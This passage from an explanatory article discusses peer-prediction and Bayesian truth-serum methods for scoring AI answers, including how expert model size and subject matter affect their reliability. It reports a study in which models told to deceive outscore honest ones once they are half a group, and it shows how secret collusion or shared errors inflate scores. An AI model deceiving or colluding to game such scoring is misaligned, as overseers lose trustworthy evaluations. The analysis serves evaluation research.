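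A weak expert was an advantage. Qiu and colleagues compare it to a juror who can't work out the case alone and has to rely on witnesses, so an honest witness helps a lot and a lying one does a lot of damage. A strong expert can already predict most answers and learns little from either. In a test on individual answers, scores from a 500-million-parameter expert had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the correlation was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. The same 7-billion-parameter model did better as an ordinary judge, with a correlation of 0.24. If a capable and trustworthy judge is available, using it directly is therefore probably better.

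Results also varied greatly by subject. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between average scores and average accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suggest that models start from more similar beliefs in science. Another possibility is that the expert can learn a good deal about other models' reasoning from reasoning about a mathematical problem, but little about the next model's answer from one isolated fact.

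### Collusion and shared errors

Subtracting the "before" probability is meant to stop models from scoring well by all giving the same empty answer. If the expert knows that everyone always says yes, it gives "yes" a probability of 100% both before and after reading, so everyone scores zero. But this works only if the expert knows. In the earlier example, two honest raters would each score 0.015 on average under this formula. If they secretly agreed to approve everything, and the expert still forecast as if they were honest, they would each score ln(0.71 / 0.65), or about 0.09.

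Qiu and colleagues found a related weakness when they told some models in a group of four Llama models to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest models scored higher when only one model was deceptive, but the deceptive ones scored higher once they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller expert, the weakness was less pronounced and honest models still mostly scored higher. The deceptive models had separate instructions and no plan to coordinate, so deliberate collusion could be harder to resist, and Qiu and colleagues' proofs don't cover it.

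Models built on the same base tend to make the same mistakes, so they can also behave as if they had colluded. Berti-Equille tested standard methods that estimate each agent's reliability from how often it agrees with the emerging consensus. On her general-knowledge questions, these methods ranked the large group of weak Llama agents as the most reliable and did worse than a plain majority vote. Discounting agents that share errors doesn't help if the method has to identify the errors itself, because when a group is large enough to determine the consensus, the method counts its mistakes as correct answers.

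*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a version of the surprisingly popular rule for models does worse on average than a majority vote. This version forecasts each model's answer from the other models' answers, using how often their answers usually go together, instead of asking the models for predictions. A popular answer therefore raises its own forecast and looks less surprising, even when it is popular because it is right. The paper proposes an inverse rule, which makes the forecasts from the answers the other models did *not* give, and proves that this rule beats a majority vote under the same assumptions.

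### Honest reports of false beliefs

Suppose 100 people rate an AI's advice to double the next dose after missing one. The advice is wrong for this medicine, but 90 of the raters learned it as a general rule and sincerely think it is right. The other ten are pharmacists who know it is wrong. Peer prediction gives the 90 no reason to change their reports, because they are already honest and their reports predict one another very well. Paying them more would not teach them that the advice is wrong.

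It may even tempt the pharmacists to lie. A pharmacist knows that the advice is wrong and that most people will approve it. If the payer asks only for her verdict and uses it to forecast someone else's, she can improve the forecast by approving too. Miller and colleagues compare this to the problem of a yes-man, who knows both what he thinks and what his boss will think. They recommend asking raters about separate aspects of an answer, so that each report captures one kind of knowledge. That would be difficult here because the pharmacist's verdict and her knowledge of other people's mistake concern the same question.

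The Bayesian truth serum handles this case better because it collects the prediction separately. If the 90 expect only 2% to reject the advice and the pharmacists expect 10%, the pharmacists' answer is much more common than predicted, and they score about 1.45 each for it. The surprisingly popular rule would also select their answer. But if the panel included no pharmacists, all 100 people would approve and neither method could detect the error. The same is true of a panel of AI models that all share a mistake.

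Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that their rule finds the answer that best fits the group's evidence, and that this answer may be false if the evidence is incomplete or misleading. They suggest making this explicit in the question, for example by asking whether something is more likely than not "given current evidence".

A payer who can check even a few answers has a simpler option. Miller and colleagues note in passing that such a payer could pay raters for how well their reports predict his own findings, and could also use other raters' reports to make the payments more reliable. In the example, one call to the manufacturer would be more useful than another hundred ratings from people who had learned the same rule.
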